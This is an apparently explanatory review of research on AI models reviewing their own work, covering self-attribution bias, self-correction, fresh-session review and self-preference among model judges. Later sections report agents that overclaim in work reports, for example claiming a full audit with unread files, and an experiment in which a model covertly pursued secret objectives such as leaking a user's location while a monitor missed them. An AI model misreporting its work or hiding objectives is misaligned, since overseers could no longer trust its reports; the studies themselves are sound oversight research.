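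Even this comparison may contain a second cue because, according to the appendix, the judge is told that a different model produced the work. If this was so in every run, it could have weakened the bias towards other models' patches, and the difference would not be due only to the model recognising its own output.

Recognizing its own work doesn't seem to be enough to make a model lenient. The researchers' blog post, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, reports that models showed little extra leniency towards their own patches in a new context. The effect was strongest when the output was the model's own and also appeared in its own turn.

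Fixed examples can sometimes reveal the bias. Khullar and colleagues found clear shifts in 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. But when the models rated the harm in prepared essays, the direction of the average shift differed between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient when an essay was presented as its own, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. Seven of the ten models were harsher on average. A developer could therefore find a bias, no bias or the opposite bias, depending on which fixed examples the test used.

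### How a model might recognise its own output

Experiments on models' internal states may explain why both the text and the turn matter. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly sure of one. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts, presenting each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no turn markers.

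Entropy was lowest for the model's own answers in all three formats, and lower still when those answers were in the assistant's turn. When all five models read the text in the assistant's turn, each had the lowest entropy on its own text. The original version of Llama, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed no difference on its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

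The combination resembles the one in the patch ratings, where the effect was strongest when a model's own text appeared in its own turn. However, lower entropy means only that a model is surer of its next word, and a model could become surer that a patch is bad. G. and Lindsey never asked for a review, so the connection to leniency is plausible but untested.

Newer models can also sometimes tell that someone has tampered with their turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) established which of two everyday options, such as indie games or blockbusters, a model consistently preferred, then planted text in its turn arguing for the other. When asked whether any of its text had come from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these plants, depending on the method, and never flagged untouched text. It also often went back to its usual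 preference but said the planted text was its own.

If a model recognises planted text as foreign and disregards it, a test will underestimate how much the model favours its own writing. The model may do this without saying that it has noticed. In a separate test, models almost never mentioned a replaced turn when the researchers only asked them to continue the conversation.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim SWE-bench work as their own if it had succeeded. If models disown work that looks bad, they could be especially unlikely to treat planted faulty patches as their own, which would hide the bias in the cases where it does the most damage. Wang and colleagues didn't collect quality ratings, so this is only a possibility.

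### When a label makes a difference

The first of two apparent contradictions between results concerns labels. Khullar and colleagues told the judge that an insecure patch was its own, told it that the patch was another model's, or didn't say who wrote it. A model's average scores in these conditions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. But when Kumaran and colleagues credited a visible answer to another model, the tendency to keep that answer disappeared.

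The two experiments changed the label from different starting points. Khullar and colleagues put the patch in the user's message every time. Writing "you wrote this" above it gives the model a claim about authorship, but the structure of the conversation still presents the patch as something the user supplied. Kumaran and colleagues started from an answer that the model had reason to treat as its own and then credited it to someone else. A label may be too weak to create a sense of authorship in a new context but strong enough to cancel one that already exists. (Other changes in the wording of their message could also have contributed.)

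G. and Lindsey have some evidence that stated and implied authorship work differently inside a model. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to report whether someone had planted the start of its answer, then altered its internal record of the user's question so that the report changed. The part of the alteration in the model's representations of surprise and entropy had no effect on the report, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. So a model's explicit judgement of who wrote something seems not to rely on the signals of surprise that affect its entropy, and a label could influence one without the other.

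Labels alone can also have a modest effect. In their experiment with story elements, Chae and colleagues found that models gave their own selections an average score of 4.92 when these were labeled as their own and 4.50 when they were labeled as another model's. For selections that were another model's, the scores under the same two labels were 4.91 and 4.48. The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. This is consistent with the patch experiment, where labels changed scores by up to half a point, which Khullar and colleagues reasonably call small next to the effect of the model's own turn. Labels may also matter more for story elements because there is no test suite to check a judge's score against.

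A direct test would leave a freshly written patch in the model's own turn and add a statement that another model wrote it. If the bias disappeared, such a statement could cancel it, whether or not the statement was true. If the bias remained, the position of the patch would matter more than what the model had been told about its author.

### When reasoning helps

The studies also appear to contradict each other on whether reasoning helps. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek solved 91.6% of the school problems with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with the error in the user's message. But when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the danger of its patches, the bias did not change consistently.

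The two findings differ partly because Tsui compared models with different training, while Khullar and colleagues varied how much a single model reasoned. If training on corrections removes the blind spot, a model that has already had that training won't necessarily improve further with a larger reasoning budget.

The tasks also differ. A model can recalculate 5 × 16, see that the result isn't 96 and continue with the right number. To rate a patch's risk, it has to judge how much a hazard matters, which it can't check by calculation. Extra reasoning could produce excuses for the patch as easily as objections to it.

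This difference matters more because Tsui's scoring counts a right final answer as a success, and Chen, Su and colleagues showed that models often reach the right answer without mentioning the error. Some reasoning models still did better on their stricter test. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim every time in a small check, and gpt-oss-20B rejected it in 76.7% of cases after only a request to audit. Qwen3-30B, also a reasoning model, rejected it in 53.3% of cases, and in 83.3% when the claim appeared as a memory. So reasoning seems to help models report arithmetic errors, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

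Khullar and colleagues noticed that the bias weakened in some cases when the model reasoned for longer. They suggest that longer reasoning makes the review more off-policy. The software removes the reasoning that led to the patch, so the model reviews its patch in a different context from the one it wrote it in. If they are right, the weaker bias would be a side effect of the format rather than a benefit of thinking harder. The budget test also measured only leniency, so more reasoning might still help a model tell good patches from bad.

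### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that were already old by late 2026. Wang and colleagues tested some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but studied whether the models recognised their own turns, not how well they reviewed them. No one appears to have published a repeat of Tsui's test or of the patch ratings on GPT-6-generation models.

The closest evidence comes from *SIRIS* (November 2026), which tests whether models can tell when a faulty simulation has invalidated a recommendation in computer systems research. Thirteen models made a choice and then reviewed it. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

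GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, had initially abandoned too many recommendations that were still valid, and their reviews helped mainly by restoring these. An author that rejects too much at first can benefit from a review that makes it more accepting, but the same change would look like leniency in a test that contained only faulty work. Comparing a model's choices before and after review also doesn't show whether a fresh copy of the model would have reviewed the first choice better.

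## Trials of whole review procedures: same session against new session

Moving a check from the old conversation to a new one changes several things at once, and trials of whole procedures measure the combined effect. Such trials are more useful for deciding how to work, but they make it harder to tell what caused a difference. The earliest trials tested only checks done in the old conversation.

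### Rechecking without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from this, but their software stopped the process as soon as the answer was right, so a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues let the models decide whether to change their answers. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

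| Model | Mathematics: first answer | After one review | After two | Common sense: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model did worse after reviewing. Some of the drops were small. GPT-4-Turbo answered 200 questions of each kind, so its fall from 91.5% to 88.0% in mathematics amounts to seven questions. GPT-3.5's large drop on common sense was measured on 1,221 questions. These were multiple-choice questions whose wrong options often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards another option.

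When the software stopped GPT-3.5 as soon as it gave the right answer, its accuracy on the same questions reached 89.7%. This is weak evidence of self-correction, because random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so two guesses among the four that remain after a wrong answer would fix half of the mistakes and bring accuracy to about 88%.

These models weren't too lenient with themselves. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones, so it had trouble telling the two apart. Huang, Chen and colleagues also point out that a review requires extra calls to the model, which a developer could use in other ways. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another's answers, using nine responses in all, solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine separate answers solved 88.2%.

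In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions that would test the facts in it, answer those questions, and revise the draft. If the draft gives Boston as a politician's birthplace, one question might be where the politician was born. In the "joint" version, the model answers with the draft in view and can repeat "Boston". In the "factored" version, each question gets its own prompt without the draft. The versions that hid the draft generally did better, which suggests that a model checks its own draft better when it can't see the draft while answering the questions. Hiding the draft doesn't catch an error if the model makes the same error again when it answers the question.

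Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed studies of self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found none in which a model had corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback that it or another model had produced when prompted. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as test results, and on a few tasks that suit it unusually well. It also worked after large-scale fine-tuning, so developers might be able to train models to do it.

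### Newer models reviewing their own drafts

Reasoning models have had training of roughly that kind, and at least some now improve their work by reviewing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running the code and returned a final program. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests, how many failing drafts the reviewer fixed, and how many passing drafts it broke.

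| Writer | Draft alone | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failures when it reviewed its own work, a significant improvement (p = 0.022 after correction for multiple comparisons). Claude's reviews of its own work made no difference overall, perhaps because it had already done more checking while writing. Claude spent more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on its drafts.

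This result is much better than in 2023, but the procedure changed along with the models. Every reviewer worked in a separate call and saw the draft as a "submitted solution", with no history and no author's name. The trial had no same-session condition, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new context.

The reviewer also had to return a whole program, so it could ignore the draft and solve the problem again. Some of GPT-5.5's 33 failures were probably bad luck that a second attempt from scratch would also have fixed. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program. A fairer test of reviewing would also have GPT-5.5 solve each problem a second time without seeing its first attempt.

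Review by a different model did not always improve the work. GPT-5.5 made Claude's work significantly worse, in one case by replacing a working solution with a new design that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether the draft needs any change before it writes anything.

The same model can also do better as a reviewer for reasons unrelated to bias, and *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several. A reviewer that compares several attempts may notice a discrepancy that no single attempt would reveal. It can concentrate on testing one claim, look up a source for it, and follow checking procedures written by people or based on earlier failures. A new session often comes with a narrower task, so a fair comparison has to give the author that task too.

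### Cross-Context Review

Song's *Cross-Context Review* directly compares reviews in the old session with reviews in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each. For example, one function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model then reviewed each artifact three times in each of four conditions, making 360 reviews.

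| What the reviewer had | Findings per review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, original request and artifact | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column differs slightly from what the formula gives for the averages.)

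The paper's first version, from March 2026, reported that a new session beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.008). Song has since withdrawn that claim, but summaries often still repeat it. The original test used only the first of the three runs, and the first version wrongly stated that the same ranking held in all of them. The F1 scores for each run show how much the runs differed.

| What the reviewer had | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
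|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session, request and artifact | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song excluded the third run of single same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be the model's own output. The advantage of a new session is just significant when all three runs are included (p = 0.043), but without the third run it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

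Only the comparison with a *second* review in the same session, where the reviewer could see its first, holds up (p = 0.004). Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a new session. But even this result comes mostly from the first run. The new session was ahead by 18.5 points in run 1 and 2.5 in run 2, and very slightly behind in run 3. The new-session reviewers matched 56 of the 150 errors in run 1, 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3. Such large differences would be rare if the runs differed only by chance, so something else about the first run may have been different.

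The language of the reviews is another possible cause. According to the revised paper, the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, like the conversation they were in, while the new-session reviewers wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the new session. But the program that matched findings to planted errors looked for words they shared with Korean descriptions of the errors, which would count against the new session. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

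The "same session" also may not have closely resembled a real one. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the author was looking for mistakes it hadn't made while writing. Song also ran every review through a tool that opens a new context, so Song would have had to supply the conversation history in the prompt, and no record remains of the prompts the reviewers received.

Reviewers in the same session reported more findings than reviewers in a new session, and matched slightly more of the planted errors. If authors are lenient, the same-session reviewers should have reported fewer findings. The new session had a slightly higher F1 only because its precision was higher, and precision depends partly on how many unplanted problems a reviewer mentions. This trial therefore gives no sign of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured when a model's own patch was in its previous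 turn. Song had expected a new session to remove the trigger for Tsui's blind spot, but didn't measure the blind spot.

Reviewers who saw the original request did no better than those who saw only the artifact, and possibly worse (p = 0.057). This isn't a good reason to withhold requests in general, because the planted errors were mostly wrong facts, contradictions and omissions. A reviewer can often find these without knowing what the user asked for, unlike the wrong expiry time in Farrag's example.

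### More rounds and another model

Song also tested whether a fresh reviewer improves with more rounds, again with 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors. In one version, the reviewer could question the author, read the replies and review again. F1 fell from 0.376 for a single review to 0.303, and a second review with no access to the first exchange scored lower still, at 0.263.

The extra rounds raised recall by 8 percentage points, but they also raised false alarms from 5.2 to 8.5 per review. With five planted errors in each artifact, a user would read about eight more false alarms for every extra error found. Song's two explanations are that reviewers who have run out of real errors invent some, and that reviewers who have read the questions and answers begin to criticise the conversation instead of the artifact.

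The size of the drop is uncertain, because the single-review score of 0.376 is close to the best of the three runs in the first experiment and far above their average of 0.286. Compared with that average, 0.303 wouldn't look like a drop at all. In the follow-up of October 2026, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, no longer relies on the conclusions of these earlier experiments. (The follow-up also states that the extra rounds did not improve recall, which conflicts with the original figures.)

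Further rounds can help when each reviewer looks for something different. Song used the method on the first paper itself. A new session found 15 errors in the draft, including figures in the summary that didn't match the results. A later session focused on the references found that 7 of 15 entries had wrong or invented author names. The false statement about the ranking still reached the published version.

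For the follow-up, Song had three models from other developers review the same 30 artifacts. The best of them, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 32.1% when it saw only the artifact, which was not significantly different from Claude's 28.6% in a new session. Song also measured how much the findings of each pair of reviews overlapped, dividing the number of errors that both found by the number that at least one found.

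| Pair of reviews | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude in two new sessions | 52.2% |
| Claude in a new session and in the same session | 59.9% |
| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |

The second figure is higher than the first. It should have been low if the old conversation had kept the author from seeing particular errors, because the author would then have found them in a new session. A new session gave Claude another chance to find much the same errors, while a different model found somewhat different ones.

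This matters most to a developer who can run two reviews. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (p = 0.006). But on the 29 artifacts where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so the gain could come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. Song also took the figures of 64 and 85 from some of the best runs. Across other combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and the Claude pairs 30% to 43%.

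### Real mistakes by coding agents

In ordinary work, a reviewer has to find mistakes that the author has already missed. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, collected a large set of such mistakes. They gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests based on the history of real software projects. An agent could test its work freely within a time limit, and submitted it when it believed the request was complete. Hidden tests then checked whether the work met the request.

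The researchers took 109 faulty implementations from each agent and paired each one with a sound one that the agent wrote for the same request. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 items, each in a new session without the author's name. Unlike reviewers in the other trials so far, the models could write and run their own tests.

The models were very bad at telling faulty implementations from sound ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, rejected 23% of the faulty implementations and 8% of the sound ones (d′ of about 0.68). GPT-6 Astra was much stricter but barely better than chance, rejecting 60% of the faulty ones and 58% of the sound ones (d′ of about 0.03).

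Some of these faults may have been nearly impossible to find, because a reviewer can't reject code for lacking behaviour that the description doesn't clearly ask for. A model used the hidden tests to write the descriptions of the requests. Three models checked the descriptions for gaps, but two strong models had failed to complete about a fifth of the requests in up to 16 attempts.

The review experiment had no same-session condition, but the model that wrote each faulty implementation had already checked it before submitting it. The results therefore suggest how much a review in a new session adds to that first check. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty work, so a fresh copy caught at most 9% of the mistakes that the original session had let through. The three GPT models caught more of their own mistakes but still accepted between 68% and 82% of their faulty work.

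The GPT models were far more generous to their own code than to anyone else's, even though nothing in the session identified the author.

| The three GPT models as reviewers | Own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementations accepted | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Sound implementations rejected | 14–34% | 45–61% |

Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91% of its own faulty work and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference. Khullar and colleagues had reported that models reviewing in a new context were hardly more lenient towards their own patches, so the difference seems to depend on the model or the task.

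Commitment and the old conversation can't explain the difference, because the reviewer had neither. A more likely explanation is that a model interprets an ambiguous request the same way each time. Its own code fits that interpretation, right or wrong, while another model's code may not. This would explain why the GPT models accepted more of their own code, both sound and faulty. If so, a different model may reject more faulty work, but only because it rejects more work overall, including sound work.

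A new session also doesn't erase what a model learned in training. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed plausible patches for published bugs, and in 107 of 270 reviews it relied on its memory of the official fix. In those reviews it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches, compared with 54 of 117 in the rest. The patches in the first group may have been harder to judge, but remembering the official fix evidently didn't keep the model from accepting wrong ones.

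Outside evidence helped agents much more than restarting them did. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired between a third and a half of their faulty submissions in one round. Restarting them on the same code without that message didn't help. This agrees with the 2024 survey's conclusion that self-correction needs reliable feedback.

False feedback did little harm. The researchers sometimes told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that sound work had failed, and the work still passed after about 98% of these unnecessary repairs. GPT-3.5 had abandoned many right answers when only asked to review them. The newer models could run their code before changing it, so better reasoning may not be the only reason for the improvement.

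### Giving a fresh reviewer the author's log

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer that didn't do the work benefits from the record of how it was done. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, always worked separately from the author and could see the changed code and the rest of the project. In some conditions it could also read a log of the work, including the author's plans, abandoned attempts and test results.

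The researchers used 339 implementations that three coding agents had written for 113 programming tasks. To decide what a reviewer should find, they had a model compare each implementation with a hidden reference solution and write comments on the faults, 882 in all. They had tried a similar method on human projects, where it recovered 81% of human reviewers' comments.

| What the fresh reviewer saw | Recall |
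|---|---|
| Code only | 23.0% |
| Code and full log | 25.9% |
| Code and the author's messages from the log | 29.0% |
| Code and a structured map of the log, linked to evidence | 30.4% |

The full log improved recall in only four of the six combinations of author and reviewing software. Both shorter forms did better on average, perhaps because much of a log is long command output and code that the author later replaced.

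One case shows how the author's reasoning can help a reviewer. An agent was adding a new way to convert data in a programming library, and wrote in its log that users' custom conversion rules would still apply. The reviewer tested this claim by registering a rule that should always produce the number 999. When it ran the new code, it got 1 instead. The finished code alone would not have suggested that test so directly.

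The fresh reviewer read this sentence as another agent's claim and could check it, whereas an author who reads it in its own earlier turn might accept it as settled. This suggests that developers can use a fresh reviewer and still give it history from the author's session.

But the gains are modest, and even the best condition missed about 70% of the reference comments. Luo and colleagues measured recall but not false alarms, so a log that simply led the reviewer to make more comments, valid or not, would also have looked helpful.

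## Where a fresh reviewer does no better than the author

Reviewing work in a new session doesn't always help. Song found that it had no clear advantage over a first review in the old session, and in some other comparisons authors did at least as well as fresh reviewers. An author may not be biased on a particular task, or may know something that makes up for the bias. A fresh reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the author.

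### Accepting a correction

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or including a particular word. When a model's draft broke a requirement, they prepared a small edit and kept it only if the program confirmed that it fixed the fault without breaking any other requirement.

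The author then accepted or rejected the edit in the conversation where it had written the draft. A fresh model made the same choice in a new conversation, where it saw the same task, draft and edit. Authors rejected 15.3% of these valid edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points across 85 drafts, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there was no sign that authors were more likely to reject valid edits to their own work.

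However, the fresh model always came from a different family, and some families are stricter than others.

| Author | Drafts | Edits the author rejected | Edits the fresh models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The four authors rejected edits at nearly the same rate, while the rate for fresh models varied fivefold. The gap therefore depends mostly on which models happened to judge each author's drafts. If Llama rejects corrections to its own work 10 points more often than it would in a new session, a comparison with much stricter models would hide that. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model family judge each draft, which would average out the differences in strictness. Asking the same model in a new session would remove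 those differences.

An earlier, smaller test by the same researchers is less exposed to this problem. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each judged edits to their own drafts and to the other's, in nearly equal numbers, so any difference in strictness between the two models should mostly cancel out. Authors and fresh models both accepted 84.0% of the edits. But with only 27 drafts, the test could have missed a difference of 13 points in either direction.

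Accepting a correction is also much easier than finding a fault, because the edit shows the author where to look and what to change. The author only has to compare two versions. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against stubbornness, at least in these older and smaller models, but weak evidence about whether authors notice their own errors. Because every edit was valid, a model that accepted anything would have got a perfect score. Models that give criticism too much weight, as those tested by Kumaran and colleagues did, would do well here even if they couldn't tell good edits from bad ones.

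In 38 of the 39 cases where authors rejected an edit, they said the edit was flawed. One objected that adding a required name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. Some of these objections may have been correct, since the program checks only the formal requirements. But a model that was just defending its draft would presumably also say the edit was flawed.

### Preferring one's own answer

Research on self-preference appears to conflict with this result. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could pick out their own news summaries and preferred them to others. Models that were better at recognising their own work also preferred it more strongly. But some of the preference could have been deserved, because there is no objective test of which summary is better.

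Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming problems, all of which had answers that could be checked. The judges weren't told who had written each answer, and saw each pair in both orders. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, mainly because those answers were right. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its own was the right one 96.6% of the time.

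But when Qwen's own answer was the wrong one, Qwen still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose Qwen has the right answer in 96 of 100 such pairs and always chooses it. If it also chooses its own wrong answer in about three of the other four, then 96 of its 99 votes for itself (97%) are correct. A developer who looked only at the 97% would be reassured, even though Qwen missed most of its own wrong answers, which are what a reviewer needs to catch.

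A new session can't fix this, because the judges were already working in new sessions. The simplest explanation is that a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem makes the same mistake when judging the answers. If so, it should also prefer someone else's wrong answer with the same mistake.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this prediction. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and on which a reference model had done better. They measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer over the reference. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again:

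self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34%. The 20-point difference could be self-preference, although there were only 20 such problems. Across 50 experiments, controlling for how the judge rated other models' wrong answers removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. That average includes cases where the judge rated other models' wrong answers higher than its own, which count as reductions of over 100%. Capping these at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

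Self-preference disappeared for the kind of news summaries used in the 2024 study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points lower than other models' inferior summaries. On factual questions, some large models still favoured themselves by around 20 points, so self-preference isn't purely an artifact. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but with the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased it.

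The unlabelled part of Chae and colleagues' story-element experiment supports the same conclusion. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. With those two included, it was 0.18.

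When a model approves its own wrong answer in a new session, it usually does so because it can't solve the problem, so a different reviewer will help only if that reviewer can solve it.

### What the author knows

A fresh reviewer may also lack information that the author has, such as the intended expiry time in Farrag's example. The author knows which tests it skipped, which files it never opened, and which problems it noticed and left alone, but this knowledge is useful only if the author mentions it.

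Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, but in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent saw nothing from at least one file. Although told to explain what their review had covered, agents admitted the gap in only 152 of those 774 reports. In the others, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of 61 incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

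Smyth and colleagues detected the gaps by running a program on the log of each agent's actions. A fresh reviewer could therefore have learned from that log, but not from the final report alone, what most of the agents failed to report.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, 2026) measured how much this access matters. They wrote 4,799 questions about what agents had done, discovered and left unresolved during 37 coding tasks. They put the questions to the agents and to fresh readers who had different parts of the record.

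| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent that did the work | 93.6% |
| Fresh reader with the full record | 92.7% |
| Fresh reader with everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| Fresh reader with the agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |

One agent was working on Django, a framework for building websites. It realised that on some sites, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device might get a server error instead of being logged out. It never put this in its reports, so only a reader of the full record could describe the problem. In other cases, the agent mentioned something but gave too little detail to be useful, such as reporting a test without saying what it had tested.

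The author's advantage almost disappears when the fresh reader gets the full record of what the author had, including its reasoning. But the questions came from that record, and Xu and colleagues discarded any that it couldn't help answer, so their test couldn't have detected knowledge that existed only inside the model.

An author can also report more than it knows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that take a real action and then claim more than the action established. One agent filtered the output of a linter, a tool that looks for likely mistakes in code, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms." That line shows that the tool ran, but not that it found no problems. A reviewer who accepts the author's summary as inside knowledge can end up knowing less than one who reruns the tool.

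### Training a model to admit things

Training might get authors to mention problems they already know about. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the user asked a factual question, the model answered, and the user asked whether the answer was true. Half of the model's answers were wrong, but its reply to the follow-up question was always truthful. The training therefore taught the model to make some mistakes so that it could learn to admit them.

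In a quite different test, the researchers gave the model an ordinary task along with a secret one, which they told it to keep confidential. In one case it had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. In another it had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

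The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret task, so its recall and F1 were zero. The model trained to admit wrong answers to school-level questions had an F1 of 0.98 and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases without a secret task. Remarkably, this training carried over to long tasks with explicit instructions to lie.

The confessions were often incomplete. Depending on the task, follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret objective. Giving the model an innocent cover story lowered that share in one of the four tasks. Asking whether it had done anything harmful worked less well than asking about hidden objectives, and starting with an open question produced more denials than starting with multiple choice. The model confessed to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. The training made it more honest about its behaviour,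 but it carried out the secret tasks as often as before.

A fresh reviewer with access to the agent's instructions could have found the secret objective without a confession, because it was written there. A separate copy of GPT-4.1 that monitored the agent for suspicious behaviour caught almost nothing, though Li and colleagues had chosen tasks that were hard for a monitor. A confession would be most valuable for revealing an aim that the model had picked up in training, which no document records, but this experiment didn't test that.

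It isn't clear that models have much private knowledge of this sort, at least about whether their answers are right. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each to predict whether its own answers and the other's were correct. The two models did about equally well on Qwen's answers, and about equally well on Llama's. If Qwen had special access to its own uncertainty, it should have done better than Llama on its own answers.

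*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out a weakness in such comparisons. If two models tend to fail on the same questions, each can predict the other's failures from which questions are hard for it. An author could then have private knowledge and still predict its own failures no better than the outside model does. This may not matter much to a developer choosing a reviewer, because the outside model's predictions are equally good whether or not the author has such knowledge.

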